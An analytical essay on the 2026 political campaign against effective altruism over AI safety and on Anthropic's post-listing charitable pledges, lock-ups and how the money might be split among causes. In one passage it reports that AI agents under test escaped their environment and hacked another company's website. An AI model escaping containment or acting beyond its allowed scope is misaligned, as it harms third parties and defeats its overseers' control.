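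Thibeau's criticism of the strong version of Singer's principle is fair, because that version leaves no room for duties to people nearby. But private donors have a good reply, because the 10% Pledge asks much less of them. Someone who earns $100,000 and keeps the pledge still has $90,000 for rent, children and ageing parents. She is impartial only about the tenth she gives away. MacAskill's milder definition of effective altruism also leaves room for duties to people nearby.

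The point about trustees still holds despite this reply, but it has little force against AI safety. A disaster that killed everyone would kill about 340 million Americans. If the chance of it were 1% (an invented figure), a president who cared only about Americans would still face an expected 3.4 million American deaths. Impartiality makes a difference only if the risk is too small to be worth reducing unless trillions of unborn people count. Most of the argument over AI is therefore about how likely a catastrophe is, which loyalty to one's country can't settle.

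The criticism about China is harder to answer. Erwin's *‘Effective Altruists’ Want China To Win The AI Race* attributes that wish to the movement's concern for all mankind. This is wrong about Amodei, since he supports export controls and Anthropic refuses to sell to companies based in China. The more serious worry is that if America slows down alone, the danger will remain and America will lose its lead. In January, Sacks warned that pessimism could make the country lose the race (Bove, 2026). Amodei's essay proposed international coordination that would eventually include China. Singer's reply to the campaign, *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, concedes that nobody has worked out how to slow AI worldwide when no company or country wants to fall behind.

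Thibeau also wants Congress to make the grantmakers that fund the labs disclose their networks. Companies with federal contracts would have to reveal the values they train into their models and certify that their systems will carry out lawful orders "without an engineer's veto". That certification would have decided the February dispute in the Pentagon's favour. A buyer is entitled to ask for it, but a seller can normally refuse and lose the contract. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, rejects the charge that Anthropic's refusal was anti-democratic and points out that Hegseth blacklisted the company when he could have just ended the contract.

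### The comparison with a vanguard party

In September Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, compared the AI safety movement to Lenin's vanguard. Lenin believed that workers needed a small party whose grasp of Marxist theory let it see their interests better than they could. In remarks quoted by Yáñez-Richards for the news agency EFE, Sankar argued that both groups claim special knowledge of the course of history, which the vanguard considered inevitable and the safety movement considers probable. Both, he said, conclude that a few enlightened people must restrain everyone else for their own good.

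Such a group is dangerous because events rarely prove it wrong. If the labs slow down and nothing terrible happens, one side can say the danger was imaginary and the other that caution worked. Voters can see whether a politician has cut unemployment, but they can't check an estimate of extinction risk in the same way. The people making the estimates may also help enforce the rules. Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, a fiercely partisan article, complains that the outside evaluators Amodei and Altman want to let in belong to the same San Francisco circle. It also argues that the cost of complying would shut out smaller companies and leave the market to the labs that got there first.

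The movement has people in government. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports on the Horizon Institute, whose co-founder once worked at a think tank started by Jason Matheny, now head of the RAND Corporation. In October 2023 Matheny told RAND staff that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a forthcoming Biden order. Think tanks of every kind try to influence policy, and the export controls were meant to keep America ahead of China, so RAND's influence is a poor example of effective altruists working against the national interest.

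The Economist calls the attacks "too crude" but shares some of the worry. In its leader, reprinted by the Hindustan Times, it suggests that plenty of effective altruists in Silicon Valley think only they can be trusted with AI. These effective altruists fear a machine that pursues a single, fatally wrong goal, and the magazine points out that a small group of people could do the same.

The funding behind the warnings is a reason to compare them with other assessments, but it doesn't make them false. Some of the evidence on AI comes from outside the movement. OpenAI disclosed in July that agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked another company's website. One escape doesn't show that AI could kill everyone, but it has to be judged on the facts, regardless of who funds the warnings.

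The comparison with Lenin is also weak because his party seized the state and banned its rivals, whereas AI safety groups have to persuade politicians who can turn them down, as Trump did. Without regulation, the heads of a few labs would decide what risks everyone else runs, so a small group would still be in charge. Trump can fairly answer that voters chose him and can remove him, which they can't do to an evaluator such as METR.

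Sankar's point is therefore most useful for deciding who should inspect the models. Around the end of September, Trump signed an agreement with AI executives about this. Sacks argued on his podcast that professional auditors, not non-profits, should do the work, according to World Journal's *川普盟友將提出AI危險警告的倡議聲音 變得邊緣化*, which summarises a Washington Post report of 6 October. He had already accused METR of being too close to Anthropic to count as independent. Shortly afterwards, Anthropic announced an outside evaluation team with the consulting firm Accenture. Large firms would bring in people with no tie to effective altruism, but if the labs pay these firms, they too will have a reason to keep the labs happy.

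### Members' politics and members' ideas

Much of the campaign was about what sort of people effective altruists are. The New York Post called them a "group of woke elitists" who favour open borders. It then ran a story about the girlfriend of Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, because she writes about sex and goes to sex parties. Mother Jones notes that the story barely discussed his work. The activist Chris Rufo joked that no committee with a "they/them" on it would make good decisions about AI. The memo's author listed abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, but didn't directly tie any of them to Amodei.

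The claim that members lean left is broadly correct. Nolan and Forlini cite a 2024 survey, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, in which 70% of respondents leaned left. Respondents were 68.8% male and 75% white, and their average age was 32.4. Singer reports that a 2024 survey, apparently the same one, sampled about 1,850 people who identified with effective altruism. The survey is therefore a fair guide to people who accept the name and answer surveys, but a much weaker one to people who work in AI safety and avoid the label, as many at Anthropic do.

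Left-leaning members could still be right about AI, and some of Trump's own supporters share their concern. More than 60 people loyal to him, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed a letter asking him to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* traces the group behind the letter, Humans First, partly to effective altruists. That link may explain who organised the letter, but Bannon is unlikely to have signed it because he shares effective altruists' other concerns, such as shrimp welfare.

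Critics sometimes mix the two kinds of complaint. Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism—and Why Is It Awful?* claims that Singer's views on infanticide are a core reason why members vote for Democrats, but offers no evidence. Singer complains that the memo brings up his most controversial statements on other subjects without showing that they influenced the movement.

Other attacks do address the ideas. In *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, the right-wing influencer DataRepublican cites research by Rethink Priorities that gives three chickens, or 32 shrimp, the same "moral weight" as one human. DataRepublican adds that the researchers don't present these as absolute ratios of worth. Still, someone who used them to divide up money could easily put shrimp ahead of people, which would appall most voters. That objection is equally strong whichever party effective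 altruists support.

The survey also offers some evidence on the charge that the movement prefers hypothetical future people to the living. Singer reports that 61% of respondents would direct the movement's resources to relieving present suffering among people and animals, while 35% favoured long-term causes, which then included AI safety. He adds that concern about AI has since grown a lot, inside and outside the movement.

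### Influence, or a useful opponent

The Economist describes the attacks as a sign of the movement's influence, and Hoeijmakers has said much the same. But politicians also attack groups for being easy to dislike. Curi and Caputo's sources said Trump's surrogates see Amodei as an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety. One senior official said White House staff had advised against a meeting months earlier because "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump.

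The order of events fits this explanation too. According to DataRepublican, right-wing influencers saw Coxon's post spread, suspected an organised campaign and started tracing the money, and only then repeatedly came across the term "effective altruism". They already wanted to discredit the warning, and they could use its links to the movement to do so. Nolan and Forlini likewise think that opponents of regulation attack effective altruism to discredit a much wider public worry about AI before it leads to legislation. If so, the attacks are better evidence that the worry is common than that the movement is powerful.

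Trump also uses the label "enemy" broadly. On 8 October he posted that the White House considers anyone who says "artificial intelligence" instead of "super intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", according to Salon's *Tech leaders embrace Trump's "super intelligence"* (2026), though his government's AI website still had "AI" in its address.

The dispute over auditors is better evidence of influence, because it was about pushing out non-profits with roots in the movement that had been working with OpenAI and Anthropic for years. In early October Trump added Sacks and Michael, two of the movement's loudest critics, to his Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, which gave them a formal role. By then the administration had accepted some of the safety advocates' recommendations while trying to sideline the advocates themselves.

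Brad Carson, a co-founder of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, thinks his side is winning anyway because the public supports regulation. Robinson told AFP in November that the scrutiny had made people "curious to learn about us". Both may be right. But if consulting firms take over the inspection of AI models, effective altruism will have less say over how the labs are checked, which is where it has mattered most, even though it will be better known than before the campaign.

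## How much AI money has been promised, and how much can be given

Supporters and opponents of effective altruism both tend to talk about AI fortunes as if charities already had the money. Most of it is still in Anthropic shares that the owners can't yet sell, and the promises attached to those shares differ a lot. Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 did at least give the shares a public price. At the listing price of $83, the main pools look like this:

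| Pool | Value | Who decides | How firm it is | When it can be spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | Each of the seven founders | A public promise | Partly from May 2027, the rest from November 2027 |
| Public Benefit Fund | $71 billion | Anthropic | Anthropic owns the fund and need not pay anything out | No fixed date |
| Employees' gifts and company match | $66 billion | Employees | Employees could back out, but Anthropic owes the match if they give | In stages, mostly from spring 2027 |
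| Moskovitz and Tuna's stake | Up to $12 billion | The couple's non-profit | Already in a non-profit | Within a year of the listing |

The promised shares are worth about $260 billion in total, or 130 times what the effective altruism network moved in 2025. That comparison is between the total value of the shares and a single year's donations. How much charities receive each year will depend on share prices, how many people keep their promises and how quickly they give.

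### The founders' pledge

At the listing price, the founders' promise to give away 80% of their equity was worth $112 billion, according to an Associated Press story carried by KSL. That implies their shares were worth $140 billion. The company's prospectus supports the $112 billion figure. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 246 million shares for each of the seven founders at the end of September, or about 1.70 billion in total. At $83 each, 80% of those shares would be worth $113 billion.

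Because the founders promised a percentage and not a sum, the value of the pledge changes with the share price. Each dollar on the price adds about $1.35 billion, which is two-thirds of everything the movement's network moved in 2025. The pledge has already been worth very different amounts:

| Share price | Value of the pledge | Per year over 10 years | Per year over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
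| $25.91 (early 2026) | $35 billion | $3.5 billion | $1.7 billion |
| $73.85 (low on 25 November) | $100 billion | $10.0 billion | $5.0 billion |
| $83 (listing) | $112 billion | $11.2 billion | $5.6 billion |
| $126 (4 December) | $170 billion | $17.0 billion | $8.5 billion |

The early 2026 price comes from *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a German article on the shares, and is adjusted for a later share split. It is consistent with Transformer's estimate that the pledge was worth $37.8 billion in February, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. Transformer used Forbes's figure of 1.8% of the company for each founder. Anthropic has issued many new shares since February, so each share is now a smaller fraction of the company. Scaling the $112 billion down from the listing valuation of $1.5 trillion therefore gives too low a figure for February, $28 billion.

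The November low comes from CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. The latest price is based on the 3 December close of $121.04 reported in UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*, plus a 4.1% rise the next day. The pledge's value therefore rose in nine days, without any new promise from the founders, by about $70 billion, or 35 times the money moved in 2025.

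Anthropic's founders would be hard to hold to their 80% pledge, because the company's stock market filing reportedly says they can withdraw it. But breaking such a public promise would damage their reputations, and they have less reason than most founders to keep their shares, because they wouldn't lose control of the company by giving them away. These are good reasons to expect large gifts, though how much of the 80% will go to charity, and when, is still uncertain.

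### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced the fund, which has 5% of the company's shares, on 18 October, a month before the listing. Olson (2026) explains in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the fund can give to non-profits or pay groups of people directly. Anthropic says it won't use the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations in any country.

The fund is the least certain of the four pools, because Anthropic has set the shares aside but has not handed them over. In October the plan also still needed approval from Anthropic's stockholders, according to The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*.

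The fund could also get much bigger. If the board agrees, Anthropic may add another 2% of its shares each time the company's valuation rises by 50%. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting, puts the first threshold at $124.50 a share. The shares closed at about $126 on 4 December, but one day's close may not be enough to meet the threshold. Another 2% would be about 340 million shares, worth $43 billion at that price.

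Little about the fund's plans suggests effective altruism. Anthropic has said the fund might address AI's effect on jobs. It had already committed $200 million to studying and addressing that problem, and it said that "bolder approaches may be needed". That could mean paying people who lose their jobs to AI. Many of them would live in rich countries, where GiveWell would expect each dollar to do much less good than in malaria programmes.

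### Employees' gifts and the company match

Employees have promised fewer shares than the founders, but Anthropic adds to their donations. The company donates three shares for every share a longer-serving employee donates, and one for every share a newer employee donates. Olson reports that about half the staff take part in donation matching.

If an employee with the three-for-one match gives shares worth $1 million, charities receive $4 million. TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion and that Anthropic might add $53 billion, or $2.30 for each dollar pledged. For the match to average that much, roughly two-thirds of the pledged money must qualify for the three-for-one match and the rest for a one-for-one match (2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 1 ≈ 2.3). Employees would then direct $76 billion to causes they choose while giving less than a third of it themselves.

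The match also makes these promises more believable than the founders' pledge. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to cover pledges that employees made before 30 September. An employee who backs out keeps the pledged shares but loses the chance to direct up to three times as much of the company's money, which would be a large loss to anyone who cares about a cause at all.

A gift can count as complete long before a working charity receives any of it. Anthropic works with companies such as Daffy that run donor-advised funds. A donor puts shares into one of these accounts, usually gets the tax deduction straight away, and recommends grants to charities later. Daffy's chief executive, Adam Nash, told the Associated Press that people in AI "are giving now", but money put into his funds could stay there for years before going to charities.

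### What earlier investors hold

Most of Anthropic's early investors have made no public promise to give their gains away, so their wealth should not be counted as charitable money. The clearest exceptions are Moskovitz and Tuna, who moved a stake into a non-profit. Forbes estimates that stake at up to 0.8% of the company, which would be worth $12 billion at the listing valuation.

This is the smallest of the four pools and the most secure, because the couple no longer own the shares and can't take them back. They can still influence when the non-profit sells them and which causes it funds.

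Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round. Investors in that round paid the equivalent of 26 cents a share, according to *Anthropic Aktie*, so $1 million held until the listing grew to about $319 million. It is unclear how much of his stake Tallinn still has.

FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its Anthropic stake for $1.3 billion, long before the listing. If it received about $3 a share, the split-adjusted value in early 2024, it sold about 430 million shares, which would have been worth about $36 billion at the listing price. Charities that own Anthropic shares face the same choice on a smaller scale, because selling early protects them from a crash but could cost them most of the gain.

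### Reconciling the $156 billion

TechCrunch's estimate that the listing could direct up to $156 billion to charity has circulated widely, and it is easy to mistake for the total of everything Anthropic's people have promised. It adds up as follows, at a share price of about $95:

- Public Benefit Fund: 850 million shares, or about $80 billion
- employees' pledges: about $23 billion
- Anthropic's match: about $53 billion

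These come to exactly $156 billion, so the total leaves out the founders' pledge. At $95 a share, the pledge would add about $128 billion, for a total of $284 billion. The same promises come to about $249 billion at the listing price and about $377 billion at the price on 4 December.

TechCrunch's figure and the pledge could both include some of the founders' shares, since founders are employees too and may have used the matching programme. But the overlap can't be large. The founders have promised about 1.35 billion shares, and matching all of them at three to one would take about 4 billion, while Anthropic has reserved only 550 million.

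More than half of TechCrunch's $156 billion total is in the fund, which is not required to spend it. Without the fund, the total is $76 billion.

### When the shares come free

Early shareholders can't sell everything at once because of the lock-up, the period after a listing in which insiders may not sell. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* sets out the schedule from the prospectus, and *Anthropic Aktie* gives some of the calendar dates:

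- *19 November 2026.* Employees and directors other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares, about 316 million in all.
- *15 December to 2 February.* Four releases free up to about 1.3 billion more, for employees and some other shareholders.
- *After the results for 2026.* Up to 1.7 billion more become available, followed by smaller releases.
- *By 17 May 2027.* Up to 3 billion more become available. The founders may transfer up to 29% of their holdings from this point.
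- *By November 2027.* The remaining restrictions on the founders end.

These are upper limits, and nobody has to sell.

Staff face other rules on top of the lock-up. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, employees may sell 10% of their shares on listing day and another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most of them must use a trading plan, which fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many will have to wait 60 days after making a plan before they can sell. The rules are meant to prevent insider trading, but an employee who decides in June to sell shares to pay for a charity's new clinic may not have the cash until August or later.

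The founders' early release is worth about $41 billion at the listing price. Charities could expect far less than that from them in the summer of 2027, because the founders may also sell shares and keep the proceeds. They have promised 80% of their holdings to charity and can transfer 29% in the early release, so they could sell the entire 20% they plan to keep before giving much away. Dario Amodei has already sold 3.4 million shares, about 1.4% of his holding, for roughly $280 million in the listing. This sale is not evidence that he is abandoning the pledge, and the proceeds could even fund early donations.

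Large gifts from employees are therefore possible in 2027, but the founders' pledge is unlikely to have much effect on charities' budgets before 2028. The listing will probably not show up in the movement's figures for 2026.

### From a fortune to an annual budget

If the founders gave $112 billion evenly over ten years, they would give $11.2 billion a year, more than five times what the movement's whole network directed in 2025. Over 20 years, they would give $5.6 billion a year, nearly three times the 2025 total. Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion since 2014, less than the founders would give each year on the ten-year schedule.

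Those sums assume that unspent money earns nothing. If it grew by 7% a year (an invented rate), $112 billion would pay out about $10.6 billion a year for 20 years. If it instead lost half its value in the first month and then stayed flat, it would pay out $2.8 billion a year. The founders could also put everything into ordinary foundations, whose 5% minimum payout would start at $5.6 billion a year.

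Several forecasts for the whole industry are much higher. In a blog post in May, Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in money intended for philanthropy. JPMorgan has reportedly forecast $30 billion a year, and Wired has reported a figure of $15 billion a year from Anthropic alone.

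Any forecast of this kind depends on the same few assumptions:

annual giving = value of the shares × share promised × share of promises kept ÷ years taken to spend it

The founders, the staff and the Public Benefit Fund have $249 billion between them at the listing price. Giving away $15 billion a year would use up all of it in about 17 years, which is plausible if everyone keeps their promises and the shares hold their value. If they give only half, that would last just over eight years at the same rate.

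The industry-wide forecasts depend on more optimistic assumptions. The other very large pool is the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI and owns 26% of it, a stake Olson values at about $130 billion. Together with Anthropic's three pools, the total is about $379 billion. Giving away $37 billion a year would exhaust that money in roughly ten years, and giving away $30 billion a year would exhaust it in nearly 13. A 5% annual payout from the same assets would provide only $19 billion a year.

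Ransohoff was also writing five months before Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund, so her figure can't have included it. In the early summer the shares were worth $58.90, which would have made the founders' pledge worth about $79 billion. A forecast of $37 billion a year from that starting point assumes that AI companies will become much more valuable, that donors will spend very quickly, or that people who have promised nothing yet will make large gifts. The first of these has partly happened. But the Associated Press calls the estimate "napkin math", and "intended" describes only what donors say they will do.

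### What a fall in AI shares would do

The first two weeks of trading showed how quickly the value of promised shares can fall. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, well above the listing price, and fell below $83 for the first time on 24 November. A founder who had based a budget on the opening price would have lost a third of it by the low on 25 November, then recovered it all in early December.

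One of investors' two worries was that the AI boom might be ending. Neil Wilson, an investment strategist at Saxo Bank, notes in Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* that eight of the year's ten largest American listings were trading below their offer price the day before Anthropic's debut, with an average loss of 23%. A loss of that size would cut the founders' pledge to $86 billion.

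The other worry was that insiders would sell. *Anthropic Aktie* reports that people who bought shares before the listing paid $11.49 on average, so most of them would still make a large profit if the price halved. The listing put 980 million shares on the market, about 7% of the total. A price set by trading in so few shares may not hold when billions more can be sold.

The founders, the employees, the match and the fund together account for about 3 billion shares, three times as many as Anthropic and its shareholders sold in the record-breaking listing. Charities need cash to pay nurses and researchers, so someone will eventually have to sell most of these shares. If donors tried to sell them within a year, they would probably push the price down and get much less than $249 billion. Selling over ten or twenty years would lower the price less, but it would leave the money exposed to Anthropic's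 fortunes for longer.

Those fortunes could change a lot in that time. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its cash on hand at $131 billion. The company can meet those commitments only if it keeps growing very fast or raises more money.

The evidence so far doesn't show that Anthropic always falls with the rest of the industry. The Business Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) reports that Anthropic rose on 4 December while Nvidia fell 7.8% and an index of chip shares fell 6.4%. But that was only one day, and part of the bad news was about OpenAI's revenue, which might help a rival like Anthropic. Anthropic would find it much harder to escape a general loss of confidence in AI.

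### How often tech donors empty the safe

Even if the shares keep their value, the donors may not give them away. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". A rich person can promise most of a fortune in good faith and still die with it, because finding good uses for billions of dollars takes time and the rest may grow faster than they give it away.

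Suppose a donor has $10 billion, gives away $500 million at the end of each year and earns 8% on the rest. After ten years the donor has given $5 billion and owns about $14.3 billion. The donor could accurately be described both as hoarding wealth and as very generous.

Even the founders of the best-known companies have a mixed record of giving. Transformer contrasts Bill Hewlett and Bill Gates, who set up very large foundations, with Steve Jobs, who reportedly never took up public philanthropy. Billionaires usually waited to give until long after their companies had gone public, and often until they had retired. Moskovitz and Mark Zuckerberg changed that pattern by starting to give around the time Facebook went public, early in their careers.

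Soskis thinks AI donors may give faster than earlier ones, because they believe AI brings both "extreme peril" and "really transformative promise". People who expect the world to change completely within ten years have little reason to set up a foundation that will last a century. The same belief could also make them wait, because a donor who thinks Anthropic's shares will be worth five times as much in 2030, as some employees apparently do, could decide that a later gift will do more good. Transformer reported in March that would-be buyers of Anthropic shares were struggling to find employees willing to sell.

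Charities would also have to be ready for the money. Kumar Garg, whose organisation Renaissance Philanthropy matches funders with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months working out what would stop it from growing quickly. One obstacle is that recipients need mobile phones to receive the payments, so it raised money this year to build up its supply of cheap handsets. More complicated programmes will probably need even longer to prepare.

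New donors may not know whom to trust. Cameron Meyer Shorb runs the Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that funds research on wild animal welfare. He expects anyone who can find a new billionaire's phone number to be "knocking down their door". He has spoken to a couple of Anthropic employees but thinks his contacts with the advisers who plan such donors' giving may matter more.

Few past donors promised so much so early, and few had a company match like Anthropic's, so the employees' gifts are the most likely to arrive on time. For the founders' pledge, the history Soskis describes is a good reason to plan for the 20-year figure and not to count on the 10-year one.

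### How much of it is the movement's money

Not all of this money should be counted as effective altruism's. A gift counts if the donor compares causes and charities in the way the movement recommends, or gives through one of its organisations. The Public Benefit Fund doesn't meet that test, because a company with ordinary shareholders controls it and has mostly talked about workers.

The other pools, at the listing price, allow a rough range:

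| Estimate | What it counts | Total | Share of the four pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Moskovitz and Tuna's stake, plus a tenth of the shares of the three founders who signed the 10% Pledge | $18 billion | 7% |
| Middle | The same stake, 80% of those three founders' shares, and half of the employees' gifts and match | $94 billion | 36% |
| High | Everything except the Public Benefit Fund | $190 billion | 73% |

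The high estimate is hard to believe. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that at least one of the founders will soon donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for American children. That is a respectable cause, but not one that a donor looking for the cheapest way to save a life would choose. The low estimate probably leaves out too much, since it excludes all employees and assumes that three founders who have promised 80% would give only a tenth according to the movement's principles.

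The middle estimate depends on a guess that half of the employees' money will count. TechCrunch's interviews with staff and institutions suggest that most of it will go to AI safety groups and organisations associated with effective altruism, which could justify a higher share. But few of the staff are known to have signed the 10% Pledge, and some gifts to AI safety will come from people with no interest in the movement. About a third of the promised money therefore seems a fair estimate for now, though the true figure could easily be half or double that.

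Spread over 20 years, even the low estimate of $18 billion would provide $900 million a year, almost half of what the network moved in 2025. The middle estimate would provide $4.7 billion a year. The largest unknown is what the four founders who are not known to have signed the pledge will do, because 80% of their shares is worth about $64 billion. One of them, Daniela Amodei, was an early GiveWell donor. If her giving still follows GiveWell's methods, the middle estimate rises by $16 billion.

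## Which causes the money would go to

The movement's share of the AI money could be several billion dollars a year, but donors have said little about which causes will get it. If nearly all of it goes to AI safety, the movement's other causes will gain little. That would be a change from past spending, since about half of the money that effective altruism's network moved in 2025 went to global health.

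### The split in 2024 and 2025

Moore and Hoeijmakers (2025) estimated how the 2024 money divided among causes, and Moore did the same for 2025. Applying their percentages to the yearly totals gives these rough sums:

| Cause | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | $615 million (50%) | $990 million (50%) |
| Catastrophic risks, including AI | $250 million (20%) | $590 million (30%) |
| Animal welfare | $90 million (7%) | $200 million (10%) |
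| Climate | $70 million (6%) | $100 million (5%) |
| "Meta" charities | $120 million (10%) | not listed |
| Unknown or other | $90 million (7%) | $100 million (5%) |

Much of the large apparent increase in catastrophic risks' share of the funding may be relabelling. Meta charities recruit people or raise money for other charities, and nearly all of their 2024 money came from Coefficient Giving. The 2025 estimate has no meta category. Before 2026, Coefficient budgeted only about $10 million a year for careers and effective giving, so most of the meta money probably went to training people to work on catastrophic risks. If all of it did, those risks already received 30% of the total in 2024, and their funding then grew by about 60%, roughly the same rate as the network's total.

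Neither estimate gives a separate figure for AI, because both group it with other catastrophic risks such as engineered pandemics. The clearest figure for AI is the $157 million that Coefficient gave to technical safety research in 2025. Moore made the 2025 split with help from Claude, Anthropic's own model, and calls it a rough look. One part of it can be checked against Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026), which reports over $400 million for people and farm animals. Moore's percentages imply that Coefficient gave about $450 million to health and animals.

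Coefficient gave about $500 million for catastrophic risks in 2025. The rest of the network gave about $100 million in both 2024 and 2025, although Macroscopic Ventures, which gave more than $30 million in 2024, did not report a figure for 2025. The growth in catastrophic-risk funding therefore came almost entirely from Coefficient, and the figures did not yet show a wave of new AI donors.

### What it costs to save a life

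Large new gifts will do less good per dollar than earlier ones, because donors who look for the best opportunities fund those first. Alexander Berger has estimated that the cost of saving one more child's life could rise from about $5,000 to $15,000 or more. GiveWell's four top charities achieve the lower figure, according to Our World in Data's *Many of us can save a child’s life*.

$1 billion would save 200,000 lives at $5,000 per life, or about 67,000 at $15,000. The cost would rise gradually, so if it climbed steadily from $5,000 to $15,000 as donors spent the billion, they would save about 110,000 lives.

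Berger counts the rise in cost as good news, because it can happen only once donors have funded the cheaper ways to save children's lives. Even $15,000 per life is very little by the standards of rich countries. According to Our World in Data, Britain is willing to spend about $1 million to save a life, more than 60 times as much.

The amount funders will pay to save a life has already begun to rise. GiveWell scores programmes against a fixed benchmark, and this year it lowered the score a grant needs from 8 to 6. Coefficient Giving halved its standard for health grants and will now pay up to $100 for a year of healthy life, which it puts at about 4.5 on GiveWell's scale. If a programme scoring 8 saves a life for $5,000, one scoring 6 would save a life for about $6,700, and one scoring 4.5 for about $8,900. This is a simplification, since the scores also count benefits other than survival.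 Berger's $15,000 corresponds to a score below 3, so funding would reach that level only with far more money than either organisation is spending now.

Coefficient's $1 billion commitment to GiveWell is the largest test of this so far. Coefficient expects tens of thousands more children to reach the age of five because of it, far fewer than 200,000. Some of the money will do other kinds of good, such as preventing anaemia in India by adding iron to flour, which costs about 17 cents per person a year. Coefficient Giving (2026) also announced its largest grant ever, funded partly from the $1 billion, under which it and GiveWell will together spend $276 million on bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

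The one-off $1 billion commitment will probably raise health's share of the network's money in 2026. Coefficient provided $100 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2025. If it gave $900 million more in 2026 and nothing else changed, health would rise from half of the total to about two-thirds. The actual share may be lower because Coefficient is also expanding its AI work.

### What AI workers have chosen

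Lewis Bollard, who runs Coefficient's farm animal programme, appeared in August 2025 on the Dwarkesh Podcast, which is popular with AI researchers. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, offered to match up to $250,000 of listeners' donations to FarmKind, which passes money to charities that fight factory farming. Patel said on the podcast's page that $1 could prevent ten years of animal suffering.

Bollard feared the appeal would fail, so he quietly lined up a few friendly donors beforehand. Listeners reached the target in less than two days, and he and Patel hurried to find more people to match gifts. According to Forbes Hrvatska's *AI boom je stvorio novu generaciju mladih filantropa*, the appeal raised almost $2.5 million. Bollard estimates that 80–90% of the donors had never supported the cause before, and most of them worked at AI companies.

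He and Patel later held informal dinners at AI companies, including OpenAI. Donors with ties to the industry gave about $40 million for farm animals between January and late July 2026, according to Fortune (2026). That is a fifth of what the whole network directed to animals in 2025.

These gifts are some of the best evidence that the movement's habits are spreading along with its worry about AI, since the donors' jobs have nothing to do with caged hens. But the listeners heard an appeal for one cause from a host they liked, and nobody asked them to choose between hens, malaria and AI safety. Most of the figures also come from Bollard, whose job includes raising the money.

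There is less evidence that AI workers will pay for bed nets. Jamie Hackleman, who heads a philanthropy centre at JPMorgan's private bank, told Forbes that AI donors also like biosecurity, nuclear non-proliferation, medical research, AI safety and work on automation's effect on jobs, but did not list global poverty. Dario Amodei did give to VillageReach, a charity that improves access to vaccines, but that was in 2010, according to Infobae.

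Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) lists the share of AI philanthropy that will go to health as one of three highly uncertain numbers behind the organization's plans. Coefficient thinks the future money is as likely to be far more than it expects as to be little or nothing.

### How fast charities can grow

Bed nets can absorb money much faster than AI research can. Coefficient's part of the Congo grant was $212 million, more than it gave to all technical AI safety research in 2025. The research money went out in over 200 grants averaging less than $800,000, and someone had to assess each one.

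Coefficient Giving wanted about 70 new staff in 2026, but qualified people are scarce. Some of those it tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at an AI company, and think they would do about as much good there. Berger warned in March that Coefficient's AI giving might not rise dramatically this year. Its staff could enlarge grants to existing groups or help start new ones. Starting new groups takes far more work per dollar at first, but creates places for later money to go. Donors who want to choose for themselves have little guidance. Moore lists Founders Pledge as the only impact-focused evaluator that covers AI risks.

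Charities that work on global poverty have practical limits too. GiveDirectly, for example, needs its recipients to have mobile phones. It offers them for about $15 each, usually deducted from the recipient's first payment, according to the Associated Press story carried by KSL. Phones for a million people would cost only $15 million, so obtaining and delivering that many is probably harder than paying for them.

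The research that grants require has limited how much GiveWell can give. GiveWell (2026) reports that it made 131 grants in its 2025 grantmaking year, more than double the 2024 number, while the amount it granted rose by just over 20%. The average grant got smaller, so each dollar took more work. GiveWell is now looking for bigger projects, and its malaria team expects to direct nearly three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. GiveWell has promised to tell donors if it has so much funding that their money would do more good elsewhere.

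Coefficient is also paying people to design ways of spending large sums. Through Launchpad Funds, it offers from $200,000 to more than $50 million to start or expand funds, each with one manager accountable for solving one problem in health or wellbeing. Coefficient favours proposals that could take in at least $100 million from other donors over the next several years.

### Kaufman's case for giving early

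Jeff Kaufman, the former Google engineer who earned to give, thinks ordinary donors should give before the new money comes. He made the argument in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), a post on his blog, jefftk, almost a year before Anthropic's listing. Suppose that a charity's other donors will give it $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and that one more donor with $200,000 could give it all now or half in each year. Giving the second $100,000 now would raise this year's budget by 9%, while holding it until next year would raise that year's budget by only 1%. Giving it now would also help the charity hire and plan, so that it could use the $10 million well.

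Kaufman followed his own advice. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, he explains that he and his wife had given away half of their income since 2014 but drew on savings to give 81% in 2025.

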